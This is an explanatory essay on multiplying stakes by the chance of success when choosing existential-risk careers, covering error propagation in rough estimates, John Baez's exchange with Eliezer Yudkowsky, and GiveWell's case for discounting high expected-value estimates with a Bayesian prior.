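# Stakes times chance of success: choosing existential-risk work when both estimates are rough

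## What it means to multiply stakes by the chance of success

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Candidates include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence, and a small number of people work full time on reducing these risks. Someone deciding whether to join them is often told to estimate how much is at stake, multiply it by the chance that the work succeeds, and compare the product with what other careers would achieve. This advice is especially common in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

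Some people refuse to multiply the two numbers, usually because they think nobody can estimate either one to within a few percentage points, so the product would be one guess multiplied by another. Whether this objection holds depends largely on which probability they mean and on simple arithmetic about errors.

### The sum behind the product

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a nurse might have two job offers (the figures are invented). In a vaccination programme, she would save 100 lives if the funding holds, which has a 70% chance, and 40 if it doesn't. The expected value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40, or 82 lives. In a research group, she would have a 5% chance of finding a treatment that nobody else would have found and that would save 2,000 people, and a 95% chance of saving no one. The expected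 value is 0.05 × 2,000, or 100 lives. The research job has the higher expected value, although she would very probably save nobody in it. But if the true chance of finding the treatment is 4%, the expected value of the research job falls to 80 lives, and the vaccination job has the higher expected value.

Expected value is an average, so it doesn't predict the result of a single attempt. *Expected value*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, compares a rescue effort that has a 10% chance of saving 100 people with one that has a 20% chance of saving 50. Both have an expected value of ten lives saved, though the first would save either 100 people or none, and the second either 50 or none.

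Unlikely outcomes belong in the sum too. Cold Takes' *Expected value*, a blog post by Holden Karnofsky, uses the example of a scratch card with a 15% chance of paying $1, a 4.9999% chance of paying $10 and a one-in-a-million chance of paying $100,000. The card's expected value is 75 cents (the post gives 85, an addition error). Ten of those cents come from the jackpot, and a buyer who rounded every probability to the nearest percentage point would leave them out.

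"Stakes times chance" is a shortcut for this sum when only two outcomes matter. Suppose the future has value G if humanity avoids a certain catastrophe and value B if it doesn't. Let q be the probability of avoiding it if a given person stays out of the field, and q′ the probability if she joins. Her joining changes the expected value by

[q′G + (1 − q′)B] − [qG + (1 − q)B] = (q′ − q) × (G − B).

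The stakes, G − B, are the difference in value between success and failure. The chance of making the difference, q′ − q, is the probability that this person's work averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. If her work could also cause a catastrophe, q′ − q is that probability minus the chance that it causes one. The overall level of risk, 1 − q, no longer appears in the formula.

### Three probabilities

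People argue most about the level of risk, so it is easy to multiply the stakes by that number instead of by the chance that one person's work averts the catastrophe. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a catastrophe would have a 10% chance of happening this century if nobody worked on preventing it, and that a field of 3,000 people lowers this to 7%. The field then has a 3% chance of averting a catastrophe, which, shared equally, is 0.001% per member, or 1 in 100,000. A newcomer may well add less than the average member if earlier arrivals have taken the most useful work, or more if she has a skill the field lacks, but either way her chance is far below 10%. If she adds the average amount, multiplying the stakes by the probability of the catastrophe overstates the value of her career by a factor of 10,000, and multiplying them by the field's chance of success overstates it by a factor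 of 3,000.

Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, uses a story to make the same distinction. God will flip a coin at the end of time; heads sends everyone to heaven and tails sends everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You object that the stranger almost certainly can't do this, and the stranger answers that hell is not improbable, since its chance is 50%. That is true, but it gives you no reason to hand over your wallet, because you would be paying for the stranger's influence on the coin. Thornley thinks that people who work on AI risk have a far better chance of succeeding than you would by paying the stranger. Whether or not he is right about that, the probability that matters is the chance of changing the outcome.

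In work that prevents disasters, each person usually has only a small chance of making the difference. According to *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours. A pilot who skips the briefing on engine failure will almost certainly land safely anyway. Designers, inspectors and pilots each lower the risk slightly, and good safety engineering deliberately avoids relying on any one person to prevent a crash. A low chance of making the difference is therefore not evidence that the work is pointless. But how much each person lowers the risk still matters, and the overall danger of flying is a poor guide to that.

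Once the probabilities are separated, anyone can estimate their own chance of making the difference to within a few percentage points, because even an estimate of zero is almost certainly that close. But someone who says 1 in 100,000 when the truth is 1 in 1,000 is off by less than a tenth of a percentage point and has still undervalued the career a hundredfold. People who refuse to make the estimate are right that there is a problem with it, but the error that matters is the ratio between the estimate and the truth, not the difference in percentage points.

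### A standard and a method

The word "calculation" can also mean either a practical method or a theoretical ideal. *Using expected value when donating to charity and day to day*, from Giving What We Can, an organisation that promotes charitable giving, introduces expected value as a method of deciding. 80,000 Hours treats it as an ideal and warns against confusing the two. In its view, the best option is the one with the highest expected value, but writing out explicit probabilities and values may be a bad way to find it, because models contain errors and leave things out. 80,000 Hours rarely makes explicit estimates for careers itself and relies mostly on proxies.

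Philosophers have an older version of this distinction. In *Act utilitarianism*, Askell (2017) separates a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an action right, from a decision procedure, which is how a person decides what to do. In her example, a good shot is one that hits the target, but the gun's sight is misaligned, so the best procedure is to aim two feet to the right.

A person can refuse to multiply stakes by chance of success and still accept that higher expected value is better, if they think another way of choosing will do better by that standard. That claim needs its own support, because they will end up in some career whether they multiply or not. Askell thinks explicit consequentialist reasoning is a poor guide to everyday conduct, where it is cumbersome and corrodes trust and friendship, but she includes choosing a career among the decisions where it may be worth the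 trouble. People can make that choice slowly, it matters enough to justify a laborious procedure, and it seldom requires lying or weighing up one's friends. Her objections therefore give less support to refusing to multiply when choosing a career. She makes this exception tentatively, and it doesn't address the worry that the estimates being multiplied are bad.

There are also objections to multiplying stakes by the chance of success that would apply even if both were known exactly. 80,000 Hours describes a bet with a 51% chance of making the world twice as valuable and a 49% chance of ending it. If a world that ends counts as zero, the bet multiplies expected value by 1.02. 80,000 Hours would decline it even if the probabilities were known to be exact, and taking it ten times in a row would leave the world about one chance in 840 of still existing. Tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs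 raise a related difficulty.

### What rough inputs do to the product

Assessing the objection that the estimates are rough requires two measures of error. If someone estimates a probability at 4% when the truth is 1%, the percentage-point error is three points, and the relative error is a factor of four. Because the stakes are multiplied by the probability, the relative error carries over to the product. An error of three points in either direction changes the product by 6% when the estimate is 50%. When the estimate is 1%, the same margin allows the true product to be anywhere from zero to four times the estimated one.

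Whether this matters depends on the alternative. Suppose option A has a 50% chance of producing 100 units of value, option B has a 1% chance of producing 1,000, and each probability is uncertain by three percentage points.

| Option | Probability | Stakes | Expected value at the estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% (47 to 53) | 100 | 50 | 47 to 53 |
| B | 1% (0 to 4) | 1,000 | 10 | 0 to 40 |
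| B with higher stakes | 1% (0 to 4) | 10,000 | 100 | 0 to 400 |

With stakes of 1,000, option A ranks higher at every point in the ranges. The decision would be the same even if B's estimate were four times too low, so anyone who refused to calculate because the inputs are rough would miss a clear answer. With stakes of 10,000, the inputs are just as rough, but the options are close enough that their ranges overlap and either could rank higher.

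It often helps to ask how likely B would have to be to succeed for its expected value to match A's. This threshold is A's expected value divided by B's stakes, which is 5% when the stakes are 1,000 and 0.5% when they are 10,000. We then need to judge only whether B's probability is above or below the threshold. *Expected Utility Maximization*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, compares a charity that is certain to save one life with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The threshold there is 0.1%, so the riskier charity stays ahead as long as the 1% estimate is less than ten times too high. In existential-risk work, large stakes push the threshold so low that an estimate in whole percentage points is no use.

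Even when the ranking is open, somebody who must choose today can compare the options by averaging over her own uncertainty, because the expected value depends only on that average. If she thinks every probability from 0 to 4% is equally plausible, her average is 2% rather than 1%, because the range cannot extend below zero to balance the top. B, with the higher stakes, is then worth 200 to her, and A is worth 50. Because the estimates are rough, an afternoon of research might reverse the choice, and so might be worth the time. The 2% also depends on her judgement that the whole range is equally plausible, which she may not have much reason to believe.

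When both factors are rough, their errors combine. *Combining uncertainty components*, a reference page from NIST, the American measurement institute, gives the standard rule for small errors, which is that the squares of the factors' relative uncertainties add if the factors are uncorrelated. Two factors that are each uncertain by 10% therefore give a product uncertain by about 14%, less than the 20% you would get by adding them, because the errors will often partly cancel.

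The rule is an approximation and fails for errors of the size at issue here, but a close relative of it works on logarithms. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve, which makes "three times too high" as likely as "three times too low". Motulsky, Head and Clarke (2025), in *Analyzing lognormal data*, a guide for pharmacologists, describe such a quantity by its median and a factor. Dividing and multiplying the median by the factor gives a range that holds about 68% of the probability, and using the square of the factor gives about 95%. When two independent log-normal quantities are multiplied, the product is log-normal as well, and the variances of the logarithms add, a rule stated in *A Method to Dynamic Stochastic Multicriteria Decision Making*. For two factors that are each uncertain by a factor of 3:

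- the logarithm of 3 is about 1.10, and √(1.10² + 1.10²) is about 1.55;
- turning this back into a factor gives e^1.55, or about 4.7.

The uncertainty is 4.7, not 9, because both estimates would have to be off in the same direction to reach 9.

The newcomer discussed earlier has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the difference. If the stakes are a billion lives, and both figures are medians uncertain by a factor of 3, the median product is 10,000 lives and the 95% range runs from about 450 to about 220,000. Although the top of that range is nearly five hundred times the bottom, the whole range lies above the 82 lives that the nurse's vaccination job was worth. If each factor were uncertain by 30 instead of 3, the bottom of the range would fall below one life, and the vaccination job could be the better choice.

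With log-normal errors, the product of two middle guesses should be adjusted upward, not discounted, to get the expected value. That product is the median of a distribution with a long upper tail, so the mean is higher by a factor of e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. For two factors each uncertain by a factor of 3, this ratio is about 3.3, so the newcomer's expected value is about 33,000 lives, not 10,000.

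That result is suspect when the uncertainty is wide. With factors of 30, the same formula puts the mean at about a billion lives, a hundred thousand times the median. The mean is that high because it includes death tolls of hundreds of billions, many times the number of people alive. Motulsky and colleagues point out that log-normal curves extend to infinity, while biological quantities have physical limits. Death tolls have limits too, and no probability can exceed 100%. The mean may be the right quantity to estimate, but with inputs this rough it depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the tail.

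The mean of a product of rough estimates can be far higher than the median. The Drake equation, for example, multiplies seven factors, such as the fraction of stars with planets, to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) collected published estimates of each factor, drew one at random for each, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The median result was 100 civilisations and the mean was 53 million. About 30% of the results were below one. The mean, or "expected number", is arithmetically correct, but it is this high because of the most optimistic combinations of estimates.

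"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which the chance of intelligent life at a given star is the product of nine independent factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion. Among 100 billion stars, the expected number of cases is then 100, and the probability of an empty galaxy is about 10⁻⁴⁴. Letting the factors vary over their ranges leaves the expected number at 100 but raises the probability of an empty galaxy to 21%. Multiplying the averages does no harm here for somebody who cares only about expected value, but it would badly mislead somebody who also wants to know how likely she is to achieve nothing.

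Multiplying the averages gave the correct expected value because the factors were independent (being uncorrelated would have been enough). Suppose a person finds two models of her situation equally likely. In one, her chance of success is 20% and the stakes are 10. In the other, the chance is 2% and the stakes are 100. The expected value is 2 in each model, so it is 2 overall. If she averages first, she gets a chance of 11% and stakes of 55, and their product is 6.05, about three times the correct value. If the 20% chance goes with stakes of 100 and the 2% chance with stakes of 10, the expected value is 10.1, but the product of the averages is still 6.05, which is now too low.

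*Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?* raises this problem for a framework that 80,000 Hours uses to compare causes. The framework scores a problem on three factors and adds the scores on a logarithmic scale, which is equivalent to multiplying the factors. The post observes that users generally ignore correlations between the factors, and that the resulting bias has no general limit and can grow with the uncertainty. For example, if the second model instead had a chance of 0.02% and stakes of 10,000, the expected value would still be 2, but the product of the averages would be about 501.

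Existential risk plausibly creates this kind of correlation. Great danger in the coming centuries may give a person more chances to avert a catastrophe, but *Summary: High Risk, Low Reward* points out that it also lowers the value of the future she would be saving, since a humanity that survives one danger may soon succumb to the next. If she takes her chance of success from a pessimist about risk and her stakes from an optimist about the long future, she is multiplying numbers that rest on incompatible assumptions. She can avoid this mistake by multiplying stakes by chance of success under each set of assumptions, then averaging the products.

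## People who decline to compute the product, and what they use instead

In the summer of 2010, the mathematician John Baez stopped working on quantum gravity and n-category theory and began looking for more useful work. He was worried about mass extinction and climate change, and he interviewed people who might help him choose. One was Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In that interview, which Baez published in his online column in 2011, he asked whether the ecological crisis should come first, since AI might arrive too late to help with it.

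### The case put to Baez

Yudkowsky advised Baez against environmental work. He thought Baez should look for the largest product of scope (the stakes), marginal impact and comparative advantage. Marginal impact is what one more person adds, which he thought was small in a cause with millions of workers and large in one with almost none, such as AI risk at the time. Comparative advantage is how well the work suits the person doing it. Marginal impact and comparative advantage together take the place of the chance of making the difference.

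To show how far the stakes differ, he compared two gaps. One is between 95% and 80% of today's species surviving this century. The other is between intelligent life flourishing for billions of years and dying out. He argued that even a large chance of closing the first gap could hardly compete with a tiny chance of closing the second. But he gave no figure for "tiny", and a one-in-a-trillion chance needs stakes a billion times larger than a one-in-a-thousand chance to have the same expected value.

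The one rough input he discussed was the date when self-improving AI would arrive. He said he had no idea when that would be, and that if his behaviour implied a median it was something like 2030, but that his decisions would be the same whatever the date. That was a sensible way to treat a rough number, but he didn't run the same test on the chance that AI safety research would succeed, where a large error could have mattered more.

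The person who started *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, a thread on the rationality forum LessWrong, raised a different difficulty. They accepted Yudkowsky's principle but found the practice "very murky", because ordinary events such as global warming or the American intervention in Libya also have some influence on existential risk. If so, environmental work also has a small chance of averting extinction. The enormous stakes are then the same for both options and cancel out, so the comparison depends only on the ratio of two small probabilities.

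Yudkowsky had expected indirect work to do much worse than direct work. Suppose he was right, and direct work looks ten times as likely to avert extinction, but each estimate is independently uncertain by a factor of 30. If the errors are log-normal, the ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 120, and direct work has about a 68% chance of being the better option. Someone with no other basis for choosing could still act on that, but the case is much weaker than one would expect from the size of the stakes.

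### Why Baez did not do the sum

Baez ended the interview with "Ably argued!" and did not move to AI. When a LessWrong reader took this to mean that he had ignored the argument, Baez replied that it had changed his plans by helping him decide against environmentalism "in the customary sense". He wrote that it made sense only to do something new, and that it should involve mathematics because he had spent 40 years getting good at it. He had accepted two of Yudkowsky's factors, marginal impact and comparative advantage, but did not let the stakes decide which problem he worked on.

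He returned to the question on his blog in April 2011. In the excerpts in *What To Do*, another LessWrong thread, he describes his Azimuth Project as unconventional enough to be worth trying, though it "may fall flat on its face". The project's most visible part was an attempt to develop mathematics for understanding complex systems. He wasn't satisfied with this answer, and found it "very tricky" to work out how best to help the world.

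*John Baez on Charity* reproduces the answer in which Baez most clearly explains why he doesn't multiply. When asked where he would donate $100,000, he chose Médecins Sans Frontières because he was risk-averse and the organisation seemed to accomplish what it set out to do. He agreed that some long shot probably had a higher expected value, but he hadn't done the time-consuming work of finding one he trusted. He also thought that averages matter for small, repeated bets, and that caution may be wise when the stakes are high and the bet can't be repeated. If he could have used the money however he liked, he would have put it into his retirement account, because the security might let him do riskier and potentially very good things.

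The last point fits the advice of 80,000 Hours, which encourages individuals to take more career risk than normal if they watch for possible harms and have a personal safety net. Lack of time is a better excuse for skipping the comparison when donating than when choosing a career. A 40-year career contains about 80,000 working hours, so spending a full working week on the comparison uses about 0.05% of it.

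It is harder to settle whether it matters that a career happens only once. Many people make similar bets, so the averaging that Baez wanted could happen across people instead of over one person's lifetime. 80,000 Hours accepts being nearly indifferent to risk for roughly this reason, but only for someone who is small relative to the others working on a cause and whose results aren't correlated with theirs. The second condition is doubtful for existential risk, because everybody in the field is working to prevent the same few events. In the invented field of 3,000 people from the previous section, pooling everybody's bets still leaves a 97% chance that the whole field changes nothing. Anyone who joins has to accept that chance or have a reason to care about expected value that doesn't depend on results averaging out.

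Commenters on both threads objected that Baez could put his caution inside the calculation. If each additional life saved counts for less than the one before, a person who maximises expected value will prefer safer options. But an exchange in *People neglect small probability events* shows that this assumption is odd for small numbers. Unless a life I save counts differently from any other life, the value depends on the total, and saving a thousand people changes a population of eight billion by one part in eight million. Any smooth curve is practically straight over so short a distance, so each of those lives counts for almost the same. Extinction puts everybody at stake, so there a flattening curve could considerably reduce the value of saving them. Even then, the person still has to multiply the reduced stakes by a chance of success.

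### Probabilities too small to tell apart

The objection that the numbers are too rough, which Baez does not quite make, appears more directly in an exchange between a biologist who had left effective altruism and a reader who wanted to know why the biologist rejected expected-value calculations. The reader, too, distrusted them when the probabilities were very small, because one in ten million felt the same as one in ten billion.

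The reader couldn't tell those two chances apart, but one is a thousand times the other, which can be enough to reverse a choice. The nurse's vaccination job in the previous section was worth 82 lives. If extinction would kill the eight billion people now alive, and we count nobody else, a job aimed at preventing it is worth the same when its chance of making the difference is about 1 in 98 million. That job would be worth more than the vaccination job at 1 in 10 million (800 lives), but less at 1 in 10 billion (under one life).

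If she thinks the two chances are equally plausible, her average is about one in 20 million, and the expected value is 400 lives. Nearly all of that comes from the more optimistic figure. Someone who says she has no basis for giving that figure a weight of one half, or even one twentieth, has a real objection to the result. She would still have learned where the threshold lies, and that she can't tell from her information which side of it she is on.

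The reader trusted larger probabilities more. The difference between one in ten and one in a hundred is easier to judge, particularly when there are data on how often people succeed in a given career. This is a good reason to calculate when choosing between, say, an academic post and a start-up. But these data cover how often people get the post or build the company, and there are no comparable data on how often they then avert a catastrophe.

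Good data on one probability help little when the other is very uncertain. If the chance of reaching a senior research post is known to within a factor of 1.5, and the chance that somebody in such a post makes the difference is uncertain by a factor of 30, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 31. But the second probability is the same for two routes to the same post, so it drops out when they are compared. A route that succeeds one time in ten is then ten times as good as one that succeeds one time in a hundred, however small the second probability is. Similar options share many of their unknowns in this way. The biologist found expected value most useful for fairly similar actions, such as public-health interventions, and 80,000 Hours also recommends explicit estimates for comparing two global health interventions.

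Some people think the probability of extinction is too subjective to be worth stating. In *People neglect small probability events*, one commenter calls it "practically worthless" because nobody can check it against frequencies, and a betting market would never pay the people who bet on extinction. The commenter still concedes that we need it to guide our actions. Another replies that low confidence affects the spread of an estimate but not its mean, which is correct as arithmetic but doesn't help anyone work out the mean.

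Doubts about an estimate can also depend on its size. A commenter on *On expected utility, part 2*, an essay defending choices that will probably achieve nothing, imagines having to choose in a real emergency between saving one person almost certainly and taking a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The commenter might save the one, because anybody who is 99.9% sure must have a clear and robust reason, while the 1% could easily be a mistake. Given time to be convinced that the 1% was right, the commenter would take the gamble. As with the two charities in the previous section, the gamble would save ten people on average, so the safer choice is right only if the 1% is at least ten times too high. A rough estimate can also be too low, so the commenter needs some reason to expect this one to be too high.

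Some people who decline to estimate still support existential-risk work. Another person in the thread on small probabilities found the risk from AI very difficult to estimate rigorously, and supported research on it for that reason. To this person, other dangers seemed easier to understand and more likely to get attention anyway, and understanding AI so poorly was itself potentially very dangerous.

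### Refusals that better figures would not change

The biologist declined to compute the product mainly because they rejected utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most good overall. They thought systematic, quantitative methods were no better suited to morality than to aesthetics, and had come to tie morality to what a person finds meaningful. Saving "a trillion EV lives" (lives in expected value) was not meaningful to them, and exact probabilities would not have changed their view.

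The biologist also described feeling compelled to pursue hated careers, and ones that would probably have gone badly, on the off chance of success. This part of the story gives less support to declining to compute the product. Someone who hates a job is likely to do it badly or leave, so they have a lower chance of making the difference than their colleagues do. If the calculation still favours that job, it probably used someone else's chance of success.

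The person who started the *What To Do* thread suspected that people who accept the arguments for AI safety but work on something else are rationalising, because fully accepting the arguments would seem to deprive them of things they value and need. Someone replied that donations to public health in poor countries raise the same worry, since they too can save thousands of lives, and that most people who care about such causes reach a stable compromise with the rest of their lives. Another commenter mentioned embarrassment, because working on runaway AI made a person look like a "weirdo" in 2011, while environmental work was normal. Someone else warned against explaining these choices by motive, since people who disagree may simply have different estimates.

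These motives are hard for other people to tell apart, and perhaps for the person herself. She can test herself by asking what she would do if somebody she trusted gave her exact figures that favoured the job. If she would still turn it down, the roughness of the estimates isn't her reason. She may have another good reason, but she would need to defend that one instead, and more research into the probabilities would waste her time.

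### A minimum chance of success

One substitute for multiplying is to ignore any option whose chance of success falls below some minimum. Nicholas Bernoulli applied this idea to a game he described in 1713, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is one ducat if the first head comes on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. Each possible length of game adds half a ducat to the expected value, and since there is no limit to the length, the expected value is infinite. Bernoulli suggested treating games of more than five tosses as "morally impossible" and leaving them out. The game is then worth two and a half ducats, which is much closer to what people would pay.

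*People neglect small probability events* discusses an experiment on this suggestion, in which people said how many euros they would pay to play shortened versions of the game. Once the game included outcomes less likely than 1 in 16 and prizes above 16 euros, raising the top prize did not change their offers. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that people generally neglect chances below 5%. He suspected that they limit how many possibilities they consider at once, and thought this a bad sign for efforts to reduce existential risk. Either way, the experiment gives no reason to think people should choose this way.

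Setting a minimum chance of success as a deliberate rule is awkward when many people share the work. Suppose everybody declines jobs in which their own chance of making the difference is below 1%. In the field of 3,000, each member has a chance of 1 in 100,000, so all of them would leave, and together they would give up a 3% chance of averting the catastrophe. If they applied the same rule to the field as a single project, they would all stay. The result depends on how one divides up the work, which has no bearing on how much good it does.

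A minimum chance of success makes more sense for intermediate goals. Someone might require at least a 10% chance of getting a research post, or of completing a project that others in the field would use. She can look for evidence on chances of that size, and if she fails, she can find out within a few years and change direction. The rule guards against plans that rest only on hope. She still has to judge whether success would be worth having, by considering the stakes and how much a completed project would reduce the danger.

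The charity evaluator GiveWell set a minimum standard for the plan and the people carrying it out when it interviewed the Singularity Institute. It rejected the argument that an infinitesimal chance of success would be enough, and said it wouldn't endorse the project without basic credibility and a workable approach. GiveWell could apply this standard without estimating the chance that the plan would save the world. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell has also argued formally against acting on rough estimates.

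### Importance, tractability, neglectedness and fit

80,000 Hours uses proxies that are easier to judge than expected value and should point in the same direction. For problems, it uses importance, neglectedness and tractability. For careers, it adds leverage, roughly how far a person's effort can be multiplied, and career capital, the skills and connections that help them later. It also accepts rules of thumb, and even gut intuition when time is short, but asks that a proxy account for both how valuable the outcomes are and how likely they are. A minimum chance of success, used alone, fails that test because it ignores value.

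Importance, tractability and neglectedness pass because they are the factors of a product. One way to define them makes this exact:

- importance is the good that solving the whole problem would do;
- tractability is the share of the problem that 1% more workers would solve;
- neglectedness is the percentage that one more person adds to the workforce.

Multiplying tractability by neglectedness gives the share of the problem that one more person would solve, and multiplying that share by importance gives the good they would do.

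In the same field of 3,000 workers, with a 7% risk of catastrophe remaining and a billion lives at stake, eliminating the risk would save 70 million lives in expectation. This figure is the importance. If 1% more workers would remove 0.3% of the remaining risk, one more person, who is 0.033% of the workforce, would remove 0.01% of it. Her expected contribution is therefore 7,000 lives. The importance already includes the 7%, and multiplying that 7% by the other two factors gives her own chance of making the difference, 7 in a million.

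Splitting the estimate up this way helps with roughness. She can count the people in a field, and the count is unlikely to be off by a factor of ten, even if people disagree about who belongs in it. She can also look up how many people a catastrophe might kill. Most of the guesswork is in the tractability, so she knows to direct her research there. If she has no idea which of two problems is more tractable, she might treat them as equally tractable and choose by the other factors. That gives an answer without a written estimate, but the answer still depends on assuming equal tractability, just as it would if she had written the estimate down.

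Scoring the factors as high, medium or low makes the uncertainty less visible without reducing it. If "high" covers everything from one to ten units, two problems with the same scores on all three factors could differ by a factor of a thousand. The framework works best for rejecting a problem that is a million times worse than another, and shouldn't be used to choose between close rivals.

Personal fit is also a factor in the product. The estimate of 7,000 lives assumes a worker of typical ability, and someone half as productive would contribute about 3,500. Baez had decades of mathematical training, so insisting on a mathematical project may have raised his expected value, even though he described it as using what he was good at. But a person who chooses entirely by fit treats the other factors as equal across the problems she could work on, and Yudkowsky objected to environmental work on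 the grounds that they are very far from equal.

### Choosing without a calculation

A commenter in the interview thread asked how Baez could justify having chosen one option over another if he didn't know how to rank them. Baez had already granted in the interview that decisions are unavoidable, since even doing nothing is one. But people who refuse to calculate may still choose a career without weighing stakes against chances in their heads.

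People often support that conclusion with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a person's preferences between gambles satisfy certain conditions, she chooses as though maximising the expected value of some quantity, which economists call utility. The conditions include being able to rank any two options and never ranking options in a circle. Baez replied that someone changing career doesn't meet them, because she chooses once, from an incomplete list of options, and lacks the time to rank even those.

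He was right that the theorem doesn't show his preferences are inconsistent. A single choice is consistent with almost any set of preferences, and it takes several to reveal circular ones. The theorem also doesn't specify what a person should value. She can satisfy every condition while caring only about her family, or about doing mathematics, so the theorem can't show that she ought to multiply lives by probabilities.

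But an unfinished list of options is a poor reason not to compare the ones already on it. The same commenter observed that an unknown option A shouldn't affect the choice between B and C. The possibility of something better is a reason to keep searching for a while, as Baez did when he spent months interviewing people. When the search ends, whatever she knows about the stakes and chances of B and C is still relevant.

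The choice also doesn't show what the person believes. Suppose the nurse takes the vaccination job over one aimed at preventing extinction. If she wanted only to save the most lives in expectation, and counted only people now alive, her choice would imply that she puts her chance of making the difference below 1 in 98 million. But she may not believe that. She may want to see the people she helps, or may never have compared the jobs. The threshold is still useful to her, because if she is confident that her chance is far above it, she can't cite the roughness of the estimate as her reason for turning down the extinction job.

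Someone who goes by feeling instead of computing the product is likely to misjudge the stakes. Yudkowsky described a study in which three groups said how much extra tax they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the amount by a tenth. People who judge careers this way will barely feel the difference between a disaster that kills thousands and one that kills billions.

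Written estimates may go wrong in the opposite direction. A commenter in *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)* wondered whether people find it easier to imagine larger and larger payoffs than smaller and smaller probabilities. Anyone can add zeros to the stakes by imagining more future people, while the estimated chance of success tends to stay at a familiar figure such as one in a million. If that is common, written estimates will overrate long shots, and comparing more careers won't average out the error.

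## GiveWell's case against taking rough estimates literally

Some people who wanted GiveWell to rely more on calculation argued that charities working against human extinction must be the best to support, because saving the human race is so valuable that "any imaginable probability of success" would put these charities ahead. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, thought they were misreading their own estimates, and gave his reasons in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011).

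Karnofsky used the term "explicit expected value" for ranking options by a fully written-out formula, with no correction for how reliable its inputs are. People who use this method often admit that they are multiplying guesses, but they take the result at face value because it seems as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky accepted for the sake of argument that the errors were balanced in this way, but he claimed that very high estimates would still be too high, usually by much more than the discounts people apply to be safe.

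### Three reviews and two hundred

His first objections were intuitive. Suppose you can rescue a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you make a wild guess that giving $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. Acting on explicit expected value would mean choosing the research over the child. It would also give charities a reason to advertise impressive theoretical figures and hide the details of their work. And if people were convinced that manipulating the weather was far more valuable than anything else they could do, they would find it hard to justify a costly test of whether they could do it.

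The weather example is less damaging than it looks. If the estimate is right and already allows for the chance that the whole effort is useless, skipping the test may well be better, because the money for the test would do far more good elsewhere. Skipping it is a mistake only if the estimate is too high, and Karnofsky needed a separate argument to show that it is.

He found one in restaurant reviews. Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5, even though the second has the higher average. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, handles this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, each set at the average for its list, which was 3.66 stars at the time. By that rule, three five-star reviews give a score of (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13, or about 3.97, and 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give about 4.70. The imaginary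 reviews are BeerAdvocate's prior, meaning what one believed about a quantity before seeing a particular estimate of it.

### Averaging the estimate with the prior

Charities don't come with review counts, so Karnofsky used a more general model, which Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worked out for him. Suppose that before seeing any estimate we think the true value v of an option follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. Estimates scatter around the truth in another bell curve, with standard deviation e. Once we see an estimate x, Bayes' rule makes the plausibility of each possible v proportional to

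exp(−(v − m)²/2s²) × exp(−(x − v)²/2e²).

This product is itself a bell curve. It peaks where the pull of the prior equals the pull of the estimate, (v − m)/s² = (x − v)/e², and solving for v gives

v = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²).

The corrected value is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation).

Karnofsky chose units that make the prior mean 0 and its standard deviation 1. Zero is an average option, which may still do some good, and 1 is an option better than about 84% of the others. The formula then simplifies to x/(1 + e²). An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 becomes 5. With an error of 3 it becomes 1, and with an error of 10 it becomes about 0.1.

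The true value behind a back-of-the-envelope estimate of X could easily be 0 or 2X, so Karnofsky gave the estimate an error of X. Its corrected value is then X/(X² + 1), which peaks at 0.5 when X is 1. Above that, higher estimates have lower corrected values, falling to 0.4 when X is 2, 0.1 when X is 10 and 0.01 when X is 100. Someone who assumed a 99.99% chance that an estimate of a million was completely wrong would still value the option at 100, and might think she was being cautious. Under the formula, it is worth about one millionth. Karnofsky used this result to explain why we should ignore a stranger who threatens enormous harm unless we give him money, a case known as Pascal's mugging.

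The fall depends on the error growing in proportion to the estimate. With a fixed error of 10, an estimate of 100 becomes about 1 and an estimate of 1,000 becomes about 10, so larger estimates still end up larger after the adjustment. When GiveWell returned to the model in November 2011, one reader asked why every rough estimate, however large, should have the same 16% chance of describing an option that is really average or worse. Karnofsky answered that people estimate different charities by very different methods, so the size of an estimate is evidence of how wrong it could be. That is a reasonable assumption about how people make estimates when the estimate is a product of guesses, because the relative errors carry over into the result, but it doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

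The November post also showed how much extra evidence helps. If K independent estimates all equal X, each with an error of X, their combined error is X/√K and the corrected value is KX/(K + X²). When X is 10, one estimate gives 0.1, four give about 0.4, and a hundred give 5. Karnofsky concluded that when information is poor, we should look at a charity from many angles instead of refining one calculation. But he warned that separate cost-effectiveness estimates are rarely independent, because they tend to share data and simplifications. Someone choosing a career has the same problem if she asks five people in one field about its chance of success, since they have probably read the same papers and talked to each other.

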